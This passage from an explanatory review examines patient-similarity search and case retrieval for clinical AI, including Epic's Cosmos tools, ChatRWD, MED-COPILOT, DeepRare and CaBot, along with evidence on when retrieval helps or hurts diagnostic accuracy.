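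Hospital notes also list symptoms that patients don't have. Nievas Offidani and colleagues give the example "patient denies any chest pain", a type of statement that case reports usually omit. False keyword matches like the one on "hematuria" in the MYH9 case are therefore probably more common in hospital notes.

The difference in length caused a problem in *Improving Clinical Diagnosis with Counterfactual Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026), which tested language models on MedCaseReasoning, on a set of MIMIC cases, and on ER-REASON, which contains 25,174 notes from 3,984 emergency patients. Five of the models couldn't process the full hospital cases, so the cases were summarised first. A search engine could also use summaries to make the two types of text more alike, but they might omit the detail that would have identified the best match.

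Testing transfer directly would mean tuning a search on published cases and scoring it on discharge summaries, but MIMIC lacks the similarity labels this requires. The closest evidence comes from R2MED, where the best encoder for PMC-Patients cases was not the best for cases from the Chinese medical website.

Wu and colleagues tested transfer for diagnosis instead of search. They trained three small language models on MedCaseReasoning, then tested them on its test cases and on 302 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Before training, one version of Llama gave the right diagnosis at least once in ten attempts for 33% of MedCaseReasoning's test cases and 21% of the journal's cases. Training raised these figures to 48% and 31%. All three models improved on both sets, but less on the journal's cases. Both sets consist of polished accounts of diagnostic puzzles, so the gains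 could be smaller still on ordinary hospital notes.

### Matching patients to clinical trials

A patient summary can also be used to search for clinical trials that the patient could join. These matches are easier to check than patient similarity because trials have published eligibility criteria. *Recommending Clinical Trials for Online Patient Cases using Artificial Intelligence* (Chan, Jin and colleagues, 2025) tested the TrialGPT system on 25 published case reports and 25 Reddit posts. The system searched about 23,000 trials that were recruiting in the United States.

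TrialGPT first uses GPT-4o to extract up to 32 keywords from the patient's story. BM25 and the MedCPT encoder together use these keywords to find 1,000 candidate trials. GPT-4o then compares the patient with each trial's criteria one by one, and TrialGPT ranks the trials by the results. On average, patients were eligible for 76% of the top ten trials, compared with 30% for a keyword search on the official trial registry. GPT-4o also wrote the registry queries, but they covered only the patient's medical conditions, so much of TrialGPT's advantage probably comes from checking the other criteria.

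The results again differed by type of text. TrialGPT found at least one beneficial trial in the top ten for 80% of the case reports, against 48% for keyword search. For the Reddit posts, the figures were 68% and 52%. With 25 patients in each group, TrialGPT led by eight patients and four, too few to be sure that the difference between the two leads is real. Chan and colleagues also wrote to 12 authors of case reports about the most promising trials. Only one (8%) replied, so the study can't show how many patients would have joined a trial.

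### The collections compared

| Collection | Size | Type of text | Similarity labels | Access | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III | About 60,000 discharge summaries, 41,000 patients | Hospital notes | None | Training course and signed agreement | Intensive care at one hospital |
| MIMIC-IV-Note | 331,794 discharge summaries, 145,915 patients | Hospital notes | None | Training course and signed agreement | Adults at one hospital |
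| PMC-Patients, version 2 | 250,294 patients | Published cases | From citations | Non-commercial licence | Unusual cases, good outcomes |
| Open-Patients | 180,142 descriptions | Published cases, exam questions, TREC patients | None of its own | CC BY-SA 4.0, but most of the text comes from a non-commercial source | As PMC-Patients, plus invented patients |
| MultiCaRe | Over 98,000 patients, 139,000 images | Published cases with images | None | Non-commercial licence | Unusual cases with printable images |
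| MedR-Bench | 1,453 cases | Published cases, restructured by GPT-4o | None | Free download | Many rare diseases |
| MedCaseReasoning | 14,489 cases | Published cases, rewritten as questions | None | Free download | Diagnostic puzzles, no outcomes |
| Synthea | As many patients as the user generates | Simulated coded records | None | Free software | Too few complications in the 2019 test |
| Asclepius | About 158,000 notes | Published cases, rewritten as hospital notes | None of its own | Non-commercial licence | As PMC-Patients, plus possible invented details |

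## Similar-patient tools in national record networks, 2022–2026

Journals tend to publish unusual cases, and MIMIC covers a single hospital, so a doctor who wants to know how thousands of ordinary patients fared needs records from many hospitals. Epic, which supplies record software to 43.7% of the US acute-care market, pools such records in a database called Cosmos.

### What Cosmos contains

Hospitals and clinics that use Epic's software can join Cosmos if they contribute their own records, and only contributors can use the database and the tools built on it. In August 2025 it had 310 member health systems in the United States, Canada, Lebanon and Saudi Arabia (Waxler, Blazek and colleagues, 2025, *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale*). According to Epic's *Cosmos Governance*, identifiers are removed before any data leave a member organisation. Cosmos then combines a patient's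 records from different hospitals into one history of diagnoses, drugs, test results and procedures. For some patients, the history also includes cancer stage, genetic variants and their own reports of how they feel.

Cosmos covered 257 million patients in August 2024. Two years later it had over 320 million patients and 23 billion encounters, such as visits and hospital stays, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation* (2026).

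Many patients in Cosmos have little recorded history. Waxler and colleagues needed people with at least two in-person visits within two years for a prediction model. Only 118 million of about 300 million patients qualified, partly because the team also excluded everyone who was under 18 at the start of 2012. Cosmos also lacks records of care that patients received outside the network, and its diagnosis codes can be incomplete. Waxler and colleagues cite a study that found lower rates of lupus in Cosmos than expected, so a search for patients like the girl at Stanford might miss some of them.

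### Best Care Choices

*Best Care Choices for My Patient* shows a clinician how similar patients fared on each treatment. Johnston Thayer, a nurse who directs clinical informatics at Epic, described the plan in 2022 in Healthcare Innovation's *Epic to Pilot Decision Support Tools Using Real-World Data*. His example was an invented patient called Charlie, who has just learned that he has high blood pressure:

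1. Charlie's doctor is considering which drug to prescribe.
2. The software takes Charlie's age, other illnesses, previous treatments and other details from his record.
3. It looks for patients in Cosmos who resemble him.
4. It shows which treatments they received, whether their blood pressure fell, and by how much.

Epic's tool resembles Stanford's Green Button but draws on records from about a hundred times as many patients. Epic planned to start with high blood pressure, showing results first on a separate website and later in the screens doctors already use. In August 2026 the tool was live at nearly 60 organisations, equal to about a fifth of the network's membership a year earlier. No published study appears to have measured whether patients do better when their doctors use it.

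### Look-Alikes

Best Care Choices needs many similar patients, and for a rare disease there may be only a few. Look-Alikes therefore lets a doctor search for a disease or an unusual combination of symptoms, and puts the doctor in touch with clinicians elsewhere who have treated a similar patient. They can then have what Thayer called a "curbside consult", an informal conversation about what the other clinician tried and what happened. In September 2022 Jackie Gerhart, an Epic vice president, said at a Wisconsin Technology Council lunch that doctors would not learn who the other patients were.

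Thayer expected the tool in November 2022, but Becker's Hospital Review's *How Epic does clinical informatics* dates its launch to August 2023. Allegheny Health Network in Pittsburgh began using it in June 2024. At that time, the tool tracked the symptoms of 37 of the several thousand rare diseases, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Allegheny Health Network turns to Epic’s “Look-Alikes” tool*. Doctors who have diagnosed a rare condition can also flag the case for others to find. Hospitals in Ottawa began to gain access in November 2025.

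Clinicians used Look-Alikes 25,000 times in the year to August 2026, or about once for every 22 of the 556,000 physicians that Epic's *About Cosmos* counts in the network. A tool for rare diseases can be valuable even if doctors seldom need it, but Epic's usage figure does not measure how often a search found a colleague or led to a diagnosis. There appear to be no published outcome data for this tool either.

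Unlike a table of results, a conversation lets the other doctor explain why they chose a treatment and what they would do differently. Coded records rarely contain this information. But one doctor's experience with one patient is no stronger than a case report as evidence that the treatment works.

### The case against automatic answers

Saurabh Gombar set out the main objections to "patients like mine" tools in an opinion piece for the health news site STAT on 21 June 2024. He supports the general idea but objects to software that skips the work of designing a proper study. Gombar helped to develop Stanford's consultation service and is chief medical officer of Atropos Health, which licensed the service's technology, so he has a commercial interest in persuading hospitals that simpler tools are unsafe.

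In Gombar's example, a patient still has high blood pressure after six months on a low dose of losartan, a common first drug. The record software finds 10,000 "similar" patients and shows, for half a dozen treatments, the change in blood pressure after six months and the risk of a heart attack within five years. Hydrochlorothiazide, a diuretic, looks best on both, so the doctor adds it. The patient's blood pressure falls, but a year later he has gout, a painful joint disease that this type of drug makes more likely. Gombar thinks a higher dose of losartan or a different second drug would have avoided the gout.

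His first objection is that the doctor had no say in how the software defined "similar". If the patient's father had gout, the doctor might have wanted to compare only people at risk of it.

The patients may also have been at different points in their illness. Suppose a woman's blood pressure was 150 on one drug and 125 on three drugs two years later. If the software counts both episodes, three drugs will look better than one, although a patient at the first stage may only need a higher dose. Gombar expects such a tool to favour the most intensive treatments, which also tend to have the most side effects.

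The screen in his example also shows no confidence intervals. The diuretic's advantage in heart attacks is only "a few percentage points". If 1,667 of the 10,000 patients took one drug and 200 took the other, and about 5% of each group had a heart attack, a difference of up to 3.2 points could easily be due to chance. Finally, hospital records contain many errors, which someone has to correct before the comparison means much.

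The gout story illustrates some of these points better than others. The doctor went wrong mainly because the screen showed two benefits and no side effects, which a better definition of "similar" would not have changed. Doctors also often add this diuretic to losartan without such a tool. The timing problem is more serious because it would bias the results even if the doctor knew all the side effects, and adding more patients would not remove that bias.

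Gombar wants every tool to correct for differences between treatment groups, such as confounding by indication, and to check that there are enough patients to answer the question. He also wants doctors to be able to see how the tool defines each condition and trace a result back to the data and code. His article names no company, and Epic does not appear to have published a reply. Thayer's earlier description included previous treatments among the things Epic would match, which should help separate patients at different stages. It did not mention side effects or confidence intervals.

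A contributor to The Health Care Blog argues that informed consent should oblige doctors to tell patients what Cosmos shows about likely outcomes. Such a duty would be hard to justify for comparisons between treatments until someone has tested how often the comparisons are right.

### Studies on demand

Atropos Health's ChatRWD ("RWD" stands for real-world data) automates much of what the Stanford team did by hand. A doctor types a question in plain English. A language model splits it into parts, as the Stanford physicians did, and looks up each condition and treatment in a library of expert-prepared definitions. The doctor can correct the parts and the definitions before the study runs. The program then writes the search code, selects the patients, passes their data to separate statistical software and summarises the result. Because the numbers come from that software, the language model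 has less opportunity to invent them.

*Answering real-world clinical questions using large language model based systems* (Low, Jackson and colleagues, 2024) compared ChatRWD with four other systems on 50 questions that doctors had asked or that resembled theirs. ChatRWD used the records of 63 million American patients. OpenEvidence searched and summarised published literature. The three general language models, ChatGPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini Pro 1.5, received each question with instructions to cite sources. Nine physicians graded every answer, and the table shows the majority's verdict.

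| Share of the 50 questions | General models | OpenEvidence | ChatRWD |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system gave an answer | 58–78% | 86% | 94% |
| Answer relevant and based on evidence | 2–10% | 24% | 58% |
| Answer good enough to justify or change practice | 2–4% | 30% | 44% |

The general models did badly largely because they invented references. A quarter of ChatGPT's citations and over 40% of the other two models' citations did not exist in PubMed. These models are more than two years old, so the comparison is weak evidence about current ones, especially those that can search the literature or analyse data themselves.

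For the 23 questions that no earlier study had addressed, the physicians considered 12 of ChatRWD's answers good enough to act on, compared with two of OpenEvidence's. For the 27 questions with earlier research, OpenEvidence was slightly ahead, by 13 to 10. At least one of the two tools gave a usable answer to 60% of all the questions, so doctors could reasonably check the literature first and run a new study only if they find nothing.

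Low and colleagues tested ChatRWD under favourable conditions. All 50 questions compared one treatment with another and had clearly defined parts, while many of the Stanford consultations that changed care were simple counts. The physicians who graded the answers knew which system had written each one, and 18 of the paper's 27 authors worked for Atropos. The physicians also disagreed more about ChatRWD than about any other system. They judged whether an answer was relevant and well supported, not whether its conclusion matched that of a randomised trial.

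Many of ChatRWD's failures came from bad definitions. In one study its list of migraine drugs included antibiotics, and in another its list of leg operations included arm operations. A doctor who read the definitions before running the study could have caught either mistake. Gombar (2026), in *Evidence-based medicine needs real-world data to evolve*, still gives the clinician this role and describes AI as a way to reduce the work of producing evidence.

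### Predicting a patient's future without showing past patients

Epic has also developed an alternative to searching for similar patients: Comet, now called Curiosity, a model trained on the records of Cosmos patients to predict what will happen to a new patient. It works like a language model, but on sequences of medical events instead of text. Waxler and colleagues, from Epic, Microsoft and Yale, converted each patient's history into a sequence of codes for diagnoses, drug orders, test results, procedures, visits and the time between them, using a vocabulary of 7,105 codes. The codes record each test result only as one of ten ranges, and the model does not use doctors' notes or scans.

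The 118 million patients had 115 billion such events between January 2012 and April 2025. Waxler and colleagues trained the model on data from 90% of the patients and kept the rest for testing. They trained it to predict the next event in a patient's history by adjusting its parameters to make the actual event more likely. The largest version has a billion parameters, which is small for a language model in 2026.

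To make a prediction, Comet reads a patient's history, picks a likely next event at random according to its estimated probabilities, adds it to the history and continues until it has simulated, say, three years. It then starts again from the real history and simulates another future. The estimated risk is a simple fraction:

risk of an event = simulated futures that contain it / all simulated futures

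If nine of 60 simulated futures include a stroke, the estimated risk is 15%. The same 60 futures also show how often the patient returns to hospital or develops kidney disease. But rare events need more simulations. With 60 futures, the smallest nonzero risk Comet can report is 1.7%, and in the tests of first-time diagnoses, every disease affected fewer than 1.5% of patients. Waxler and colleagues found that extra simulations particularly improved these predictions.

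They compared Comet on 78 tasks with models they had trained separately for each task, on up to five million patient histories. Their usual measure was the AUC, the probability that a patient who has the event gets a higher predicted risk than one who does not. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The table compares the largest Comet model with the best specialised model in several groups of tasks.

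| What the models predicted | Comet's result by AUC |
|---|---|
| Outcomes after a new drug for type 2 diabetes | Better on most tasks |
| Outcomes during treatment for high blood pressure | Equal or better on 6 of 10 |
| Heart disease and stroke during treatment for high cholesterol | Worse on all |
| Sudden worsening of a chronic disease | Better on 4 of 5 |
| First diagnosis of a disease within two years | Better on 1 of 6 |
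| Return to hospital within 30 days | Better, 0.770 against 0.717 |

Comet was better on all six first-time diagnosis tasks by a different measure, which suits rare events because it depends on how many of the flagged patients develop the disease. Waxler and colleagues could not explain the results for high cholesterol. Overall, one general model matched or beat the specialised ones on most tasks, even though nobody had trained it for any of them.

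Comet also produced lists of possible diagnoses. For nine diseases of the liver, pancreas and bile ducts, it flagged the correct one more often than any of the others. It did less well with diseases of the joints and immune system, where it flagged osteoarthritis in most patients, whatever disease they turned out to have. Some of its early successes may reflect tests that doctors had ordered because they already suspected the disease.

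The test patients also came from the same hospitals and years as the training patients, so the results don't show how well Comet works when medical practice changes. The team did not check whether it is equally accurate for different groups of patients. In a later Yale study of 3,000 people sent home from emergency departments with abdominal pain, Curiosity was better than a conventional model at predicting which of them would return and need admission. Twenty organisations were testing Curiosity in August 2026, and Epic plans to build it into its record software in March 2027.

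Comet cannot yet replace Best Care Choices, because it does not estimate what would happen if the doctor chose a different drug. *Epic Launches Comet* (Pennic, 2025) lists treatment outcomes among Comet's predictions, but predicting how a patient will do on a new drug does not show that another drug would be worse. Waxler and colleagues leave questions such as "What if metformin were initiated today?" for future work. Adding a drug to a patient's history and rerunning the simulation would give an answer, but confounding by indication would bias it.

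### What a clinician can inspect

| Approach | What the clinician gets | What they can check |
|---|---|---|
| Search of published cases | Full accounts of individual patients | Every detail the journal printed |
| Look-Alikes | A colleague with a similar patient | Whatever the colleague knows and can share |
| Best Care Choices | Results of each treatment in similar patients | Whether those treatments and outcomes fit the question |
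| ChatRWD | A new study of a group of patients | The question, the definitions and the statistics |
| Comet | Estimated risks from simulated futures | Whether the simulated events are plausible |

With published cases, a doctor can notice that the top result for a man with skin melanoma is a patient with melanoma of the eye, and ignore it. Doctors have less chance to reject poor matches in Best Care Choices, because individual records stay inside the Cosmos portal and they see only group results. Comet shows them no past patients to reject. Epic (2026) presents this partly as a privacy benefit, stating that the model contains no identifiable information, although trained models can memorise parts of their data.

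Waxler and colleagues argue that clinicians can still examine each simulated future. This may expose an absurd prediction, such as a complication of an operation the patient never had. But a plausible sequence of events is not evidence that any real patient went through it, and clinicians cannot look up the cases the model learned it from.

Researchers can easily test Comet's predictions on a large scale by comparing them with what later happened to patients whose records were not used to train the model. Doctors can understand the output of Best Care Choices more easily, but nobody appears to have published a comparable test of it. The evidence for estimating a patient's risk is therefore stronger for Comet, even though a doctor can check less of its reasoning. Neither tool has yet been shown to identify the better of two drugs.

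## Language models that read retrieved cases

Unlike Comet, some systems let clinicians see the past patients behind an answer. They retrieve similar cases for a language model to read, and the clinician can open them too. *MED-COPILOT* is one such research prototype from the University of Southern California. Its designers measured the contribution of similar patients separately from that of clinical guidelines, the system's other source.

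### From a patient's record to a prompt

Half of the system's 36,000 stored cases are intensive care stays from MIMIC-IV, and half are simulated patients from Synthea. A program rewrites all of them in the SOAP format that doctors often use for notes: what the patient reports (subjective), what examinations and tests find (objective), what the doctor thinks is wrong (assessment) and what to do next (plan). Without a common format, a search could match records by layout rather than illness.

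A session has five steps:

1. The clinician enters a case and locks it, so that all later questions refer to the same patient.
2. The system ranks the stored patients by a mix of two scores. A keyword score compares diagnoses, other illnesses and important treatments, and an embedding score compares the overall course of the illness.
3. A second search covers 118 guidelines from the World Health Organization and 525 from NICE, the body that issues clinical guidance in England.
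4. The clinician reviews the results, with the most relevant findings highlighted in yellow or red, and chooses whether the model should read the patients, the guidelines or both.
5. The system combines the locked case, the chosen material and the clinician's question into one prompt for the language model.

A constant, λ, sets the balance between the two scores in step 2. The usual formula for such a mix is

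similarity = λ × keyword score + (1 − λ) × embedding score

Suppose one stored patient scores 0.9 on keywords and 0.4 on embeddings, and another scores 0.5 and 0.7. With a keyword weight of λ = 0.5, the first patient ranks higher, at 0.65 to 0.60, but with λ = 0.3 the second ranks higher, at 0.64 to 0.55. The team chose λ using 100 cases but published neither its value nor the exact formula, so other researchers could not reproduce the ranking from the paper alone.

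The guideline search uses GraphRAG. A program splits each guideline into individual recommendations and extracts the diseases, drugs and procedures they mention. It then links these in a graph, with labels such as "indication" or "contraindication". A search that starts from a drug for heart failure can follow a link to a warning about kidney disease in another chapter, which an ordinary passage search might miss.

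### What the similar patients added

The team tested the system on two sets of multiple-choice questions and one writing task. MedQA contains questions in the style of medical licensing exams, and MMLU is a general knowledge test with a clinical part. For the writing task, the model read the first three parts of 1,000 intensive care notes and wrote the plan. The table shows the results for GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model.

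| What the model read besides the question | MedQA | Clinical MMLU | Plans (ROUGE-L) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 84.6% | 86.8% | 0.144 |
| Similar patients | 85.1% | 91.4% | 0.159 |
| Guidelines | 87.0% | 95.2% | 0.258 |
| Both | 91.2% | 97.1% | 0.291 |
| Ordinary RAG, for comparison | 88.5% | 88.7% | 0.221 |

Guidelines helped more than similar patients on all three tasks. On MedQA, similar patients alone raised the score by half a percentage point, which could easily be chance, but they raised it by 4.2 points when the model also had the guidelines. The team concludes that the two sources complement each other. They may, but the paper gives no confidence intervals and no examples of questions that needed both. Ordinary RAG also did better on MedQA than either source alone.

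Retrieving similar patients helped much more on MMLU than on MedQA, even though most MedQA questions are about a patient, while many MMLU questions ask for a fact and describe no patient to compare with the stored ones. This suggests that the model benefited from medical information in the records rather than from a comparison between patients.

Exam questions also differ from the decisions the system is meant to support. Each question includes the facts needed to answer it and a short list of answers, one of which is right. A doctor treating a patient has to decide which facts are missing.

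The plans come from real records, but ROUGE-L is a poor way to judge them. It measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, relative to their lengths. If the doctor wrote "Start heparin and repeat the scan tomorrow", a model that writes "Stop heparin and repeat the scan tomorrow" scores 0.86, although the advice is dangerous. A model that writes "Begin anticoagulation, with new imaging within 24 hours" scores 0, although it means much the same as the doctor's plan.

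The test notes and half of the stored cases also come from the same hospital. Its doctors share habits and standard phrases, so a retrieved plan can raise the score by showing the model how they write. MIMIC-IV's notes include an average of 2.3 discharge summaries per patient, so the stored cases could include an earlier stay by the test patient, which would be an excellent match. Neither the paper nor its appendix describes any step to prevent the same patient from appearing in both sets. The team also did not check whether the retrieved patients were similar. They write that no gold-standard dataset exists for this, but the citation labels in PMC-Patients would have allowed at least a rough check of the search method.

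### Diseases with too few examples

Similar cases should be most useful for rare diseases. A hospital may have only three labelled examples of a rare disease for training a conventional classifier, but a search needs just one good document. Abdullahi, Mercurio and colleagues (2024) compared the two approaches in *Retrieval-Based Diagnostic Decision Support*. Their system, CliniqIR, uses the medical terms in a patient's note to search 33 million PubMed abstracts. It then ranks the conditions mentioned in the top 100 abstracts, favouring those that appear often there but rarely elsewhere.

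On records from MIMIC-III, CliniqIR outperformed ClinicalBERT, a language model trained on hospital notes, for diagnoses with fewer than five training examples. Its mean reciprocal rank was 0.10 higher on average. Combining the two by reciprocal rank fusion worked best in most conditions, so a hospital could use a trained model for common diseases and still cover rare ones. CliniqIR searches articles rather than patients, but the same reasoning applies to a collection of cases.

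*An Agentic System for Rare Disease Diagnosis with Traceable Reasoning* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature* in February 2026) describes DeepRare, which searches a bank of 67,795 patient cases. Most of the cases come from published literature, and the rest from public datasets and a Shanghai hospital. Zhao, Wu and colleagues drew on PMC-Patients for the bank, but they are a different team from the Zhao and colleagues who built that collection.

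DeepRare converts the patient's findings into standard terms from the Human Phenotype Ontology, a vocabulary of more than 18,000 abnormalities. Its case bank stores each past patient as a list of the same terms. An encoder picks the 50 closest lists, a reranker reorders them, and a small language model discards any that look irrelevant. The main language model reads the remaining cases along with web pages, articles and suggestions from older diagnostic programs, then drafts a list of diseases. It looks up each disease and removes those that do not fit. If none is left, it starts again with a wider search. A list of terms loses the order in which symptoms appeared, so the main model also gets the original description, if there is one.

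DeepRare, with DeepSeek-V3 as its main model, ranked the right disease first for 57.2% of patients, averaged over seven datasets. The figure was 27.1% for DeepSeek-V3 alone and 33.4% for the best language model used alone. These averages count every dataset equally, including one with only 40 patients. If every patient counts equally instead, the published results imply a smaller but still large rise, from about 28% to 44%.

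Case search accounts for only part of this gain. In an ablation with GPT-4o, Zhao, Wu and colleagues tested how much case search, web search and the final check each contributed. Case search helped substantially where the bank contained many comparable patients, while the other two mattered more where it had few. The full system did better than any partial version.

Retrieval without DeepRare's other steps was much less reliable. A simpler RAG system that also used DeepSeek-V3 averaged 31.3% accuracy across the seven datasets, about four points better than the model alone, but did worse on four of them. For patients with rare metabolic diseases, its accuracy was 29%, compared with 40% without retrieval. DeepRare's filtering and checking are therefore probably as important as its search.

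Researchers disagree about whether language models diagnose rare diseases as accurately as older programs that don't use them. In the DeepRare tests, most language models did at least about as well as two such programs. Reese, Chimirri and colleagues (2026) found that language models had not reached the accuracy of traditional tools. Several members of that team helped develop Exomiser, a traditional tool that combines symptoms with genetic results. Their finding may be compatible with DeepRare's success, because DeepRare runs Exomiser as one of its tools. Among 168 Shanghai patients with genetic data, Exomiser alone ranked the right disease first for 55.9% and DeepRare for 69.1%.

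DeepRare follows a fixed procedure, whereas Deep-DxSearch learns when to search for matching cases as it works towards a diagnosis. Its designers trained it by reinforcement learning (*End-to-End Agentic RAG System Training for Traceable Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2025) and credit its gains on rare diseases to the matched cases.

### Cases as writing examples

Retrieved cases can also show a model how to write an answer. *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* (Buckley, Conci and colleagues, 2025) describes Dr. CaBot, a Harvard Medical School system that imitates the experts who discuss difficult patients in the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s case conferences. The system searches more than 6,000 past conferences for the two patients most like the new one, then gives the language model only the experts' discussions of those patients, as examples of style. To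 find medical evidence, the model separately searches 1.6 million article abstracts, up to 25 times.

Five doctors read discussions by CaBot and by the experts it imitates without knowing which was which, and identified the source correctly in only 16 of 62 trials. They also rated CaBot's discussions higher for quality, justification, citations and engagement. When asked for the source of a medical claim, CaBot had the right article among its ten suggestions 54% of the time, compared with 27% for the same language model without CaBot's literature search.

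Buckley and colleagues do not report results without the two similar cases, so it is unclear how much these contributed. Besides affecting the model's style, the cases may make it more likely to suggest the diseases that the experts argue for in their discussions.

Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Brief Hospital Course Summarization in Cardiac Surgery*, used past cases for a more routine task, summarising a patient's hospital stay after heart bypass surgery. Doctors write these summaries at discharge from records that average nearly 4,000 words. The team's system, LiteMedDoc, finds summaries of similar earlier patients and gives them as examples to Llama 3.1, an open language model small enough to run inside a hospital. The team used 4,135 summaries from MIMIC-IV as the reference collection and kept 403 others for testing.

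On their own, the examples raised the average ROUGE-L score (multiplied by 100 here) only from 14.9 to 15.8. A program that condensed the record into a timeline raised it to 18.6, and combining the timeline with the examples raised it to 22.3. Gao and colleagues think that adding more text to a long, disorganised record diluted the important information. Other systems that place retrieved cases next to a full hospital record could have the same problem.

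The largest gain, from 22.3 to 35.2, came from automatically revising the instructions. The team kept revisions that improved scores on a set of measures including ROUGE-L, though it chose them using separate patients. A measure of agreement with the patient's record rose much less, from 28.9 to 30.8. The revisions therefore made the summaries sound more like the doctors' own without making them much more accurate.

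Fifteen surgeons then rated ten of the summaries, with the doctors' originals beside them. Of the 17 lowest ratings for correctness, 14 concerned apparent mistakes in the number of days since surgery. The team checked and found no such mistakes in the ten computer-written summaries, but found some in four of the doctors' ten. The surgeons had apparently marked the model's summaries down because they differed from faulty originals. Any score based on similarity to a doctor's note will penalise some correct statements in the same way.

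### How retrieval can make answers worse

In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) traced retrieved information through to the final answer for 100 questions from patients and 100 in the style of licensing exams. For each question, they listed the facts that a good answer must contain, about ten on average. Eighteen medical experts then judged the passages that a typical system retrieved and the answers that GPT-4o and a small Llama model wrote with and without those passages.

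Only 21.8% of the top 16 retrieved passages contained any of the necessary facts, and for 31% of the questions, none of the 16 did. The experts rated 68% of GPT-4o's answers as factual without retrieval and 62% with it, and both models' answers became slightly less complete with retrieval. For a question about whether poison ivy is contagious, the system retrieved passages about the comic-book character Poison Ivy, and the Llama model used them in its answer.

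Missing passages also made answers worse. When the search found no support for a necessary fact, the Llama model included that fact 39% of the time, compared with 47% when it answered the same questions without retrieval. The model seems to have limited its answers to what the passages covered. When the search found the right passage and the model cited it, answers became more complete.

These were passages from medical texts, not patient cases. A case may be more misleading than a textbook passage because it comes with a confirmed diagnosis. For example, the search for the girl with few platelets, inflamed kidneys and hearing loss also returned a patient with Alport syndrome, which affects the kidneys and ears. If that had been the only close match, a model might have adopted its diagnosis, explained the low platelets as a separate problem and cited the case as support. The diagnosis would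 look better founded than a guess from memory, although the case proves only that one other patient had Alport syndrome. Psychologists call it *anchoring* when an early suggestion has too much influence on the final judgment.

*RAR2* (Xu, Hou and colleagues, 2025) reports better answers on several sets of medical questions when the model reasons before it searches. However, the search can then follow a wrong first guess, as with the fictional cases that models wrote for R2MED. Kim and colleagues found an example when they tried a similar method. A child had ehrlichiosis, an infection spread by ticks, but the model's first guess was parvovirus, so its search concentrated on parvovirus and found nothing about ehrlichiosis.

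The outcomes of retrieved patients can also mislead a model when the sample is very small. If one patient in ten dies, five patients chosen at random will all be survivors 59% of the time. A model that treats five survivors as evidence of low risk will underestimate the risk for someone whose own record contains clear warning signs. This may be why the model in Zhan and colleagues' experiment became worse at ranking cancer patients by risk when it read about the five nearest patients.

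Filtering reduces these problems but does not remove them. Kim and colleagues trained a filter on their experts' judgments and combined it with the improved queries. In a later check on 27 published cases, 36% of the passages the model cited were still irrelevant. In the DeepRare study, specialists reviewed 200 failures and attributed only 2.5% to misuse of the retrieved evidence. They attributed 41% to giving some findings too much weight and others too little. A misleading retrieved case could cause that kind of mistake, but the review does not show how often this happened.

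### Do the strongest models still benefit?

Kim and colleagues tested more models, including GPT-5.4, in a revised version of their study. The table shows, in percentage points, how retrieval changed accuracy on 1,278 published cases from *JAMA* Clinical Challenges. Improved retrieval adds reasoning before the search and filtering after it.

| Model | Ordinary retrieval | Improved retrieval |
|---|---|---|
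| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | −0.3 | +5.0 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | −0.7 | +3.5 |
| GPT-4o | −2.2 | +2.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | −5.0 | −1.0 |

Improved retrieval beat ordinary retrieval for every model, but the benefit shrank as the models became stronger. On five sets of exam-style questions, seven of nine models did better with improved retrieval than with none, but the two best, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5-27B, did not. GPT-5.4's remaining one-point loss with improved retrieval could be chance, but its five-point loss with ordinary retrieval, on the kind of case ReCDS is meant for, is too large to be chance. Developers who add a basic case search to a current model should therefore compare the results with those of the same model without it. MED-COPILOT's gains came from small or older models, so they are weak evidence about newer ones.

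Kim and colleagues suggest that strong models have already learned most of what the search can find. These models may also have been trained on the test cases and their diagnoses, which journals published, often years ago. This *contamination* hides part of the benefit of retrieval. Suppose a model has memorised 400 of 1,000 test cases and always gets them right, and retrieval raises its accuracy on the other 600 from 50% to 60%. Overall accuracy rises from 70% to 76%, a gain of six percentage points, but the gain for patients the model has never seen would be ten.

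Published cases can also make retrieval look better than it is if the search finds another report of the test patient. Suppose a model that has memorised none of the 1,000 test cases gets half of them right without retrieval, and the case bank contains a second report for 100 of them. If the model would have got half of those 100 right anyway, copying the diagnosis from the second report raises its overall accuracy by five points, even if retrieval doesn't help with the other patients.

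Zhao, Wu and colleagues removed identical matches from DeepRare's case bank, but two descriptions of the same patient are rarely identical. DeepRare also searches the web, where it might find the original article. The largest gain was on a set of 40 patients taken from published papers, where correct first diagnoses rose from two to 28. That gain may have come partly from finding the same patients in the bank or online.

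Testing only on recent cases, as MedR-Bench did, can limit contamination for a while. Buckley and colleagues found similar accuracy on conference cases from before and after the language models' training cutoff, which suggests that memorization was not the main reason for CaBot's success.

Unpublished records are a better test. CaBot, using GPT-5.4, read referral letters for 72 patients with undiagnosed diseases and named the specific disease or gene in 46 cases (64%). But in many of these cases, the answer counted as correct was only the leading suggestion of specialists who had reviewed the records, and some letters already mentioned that answer. In 26 cases where the letter did not mention the answer, CaBot named it in eight (31%). Buckley and colleagues did not run GPT-5.4 alone on the same letters, so the result does not show what retrieval added.

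DeepRare's results from Xinhua Hospital in Shanghai are the strongest evidence here that a whole system of this kind can help with patients no journal has described. DeepRare ranked the right disease first for 58% of 975 patients, compared with 42% for DeepSeek-V3 alone. The team tested on recent patients, put earlier ones in the case bank and merged repeat visits by the same person. Because many of these diseases are inherited, the bank could still include a test patient's relatives, and a doctor would probably already know about an affected brother. The comparison also covers the whole system, so it doesn't show how much case search contributed.

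Kim and colleagues tested improved retrieval on 2,019 skin consultations from Yale. It raised the share of patients whose correct diagnosis came first in the model's list by 10.5 percentage points for the smaller Llama model and 5.3 for the larger one. Privacy rules limited the test to models that Yale could run on its own computers, which excluded GPT-5.4. The strongest models may still benefit from information they cannot have learned in training, such as a hospital's recent patients or its own treatment protocols. Testing this would require giving such a model unpublished patient cases, keeping each patient's records on the same side of the data split, and comparing the model's answers with and without the similar cases.

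## Tests with clinicians, and what retrieval leaves out

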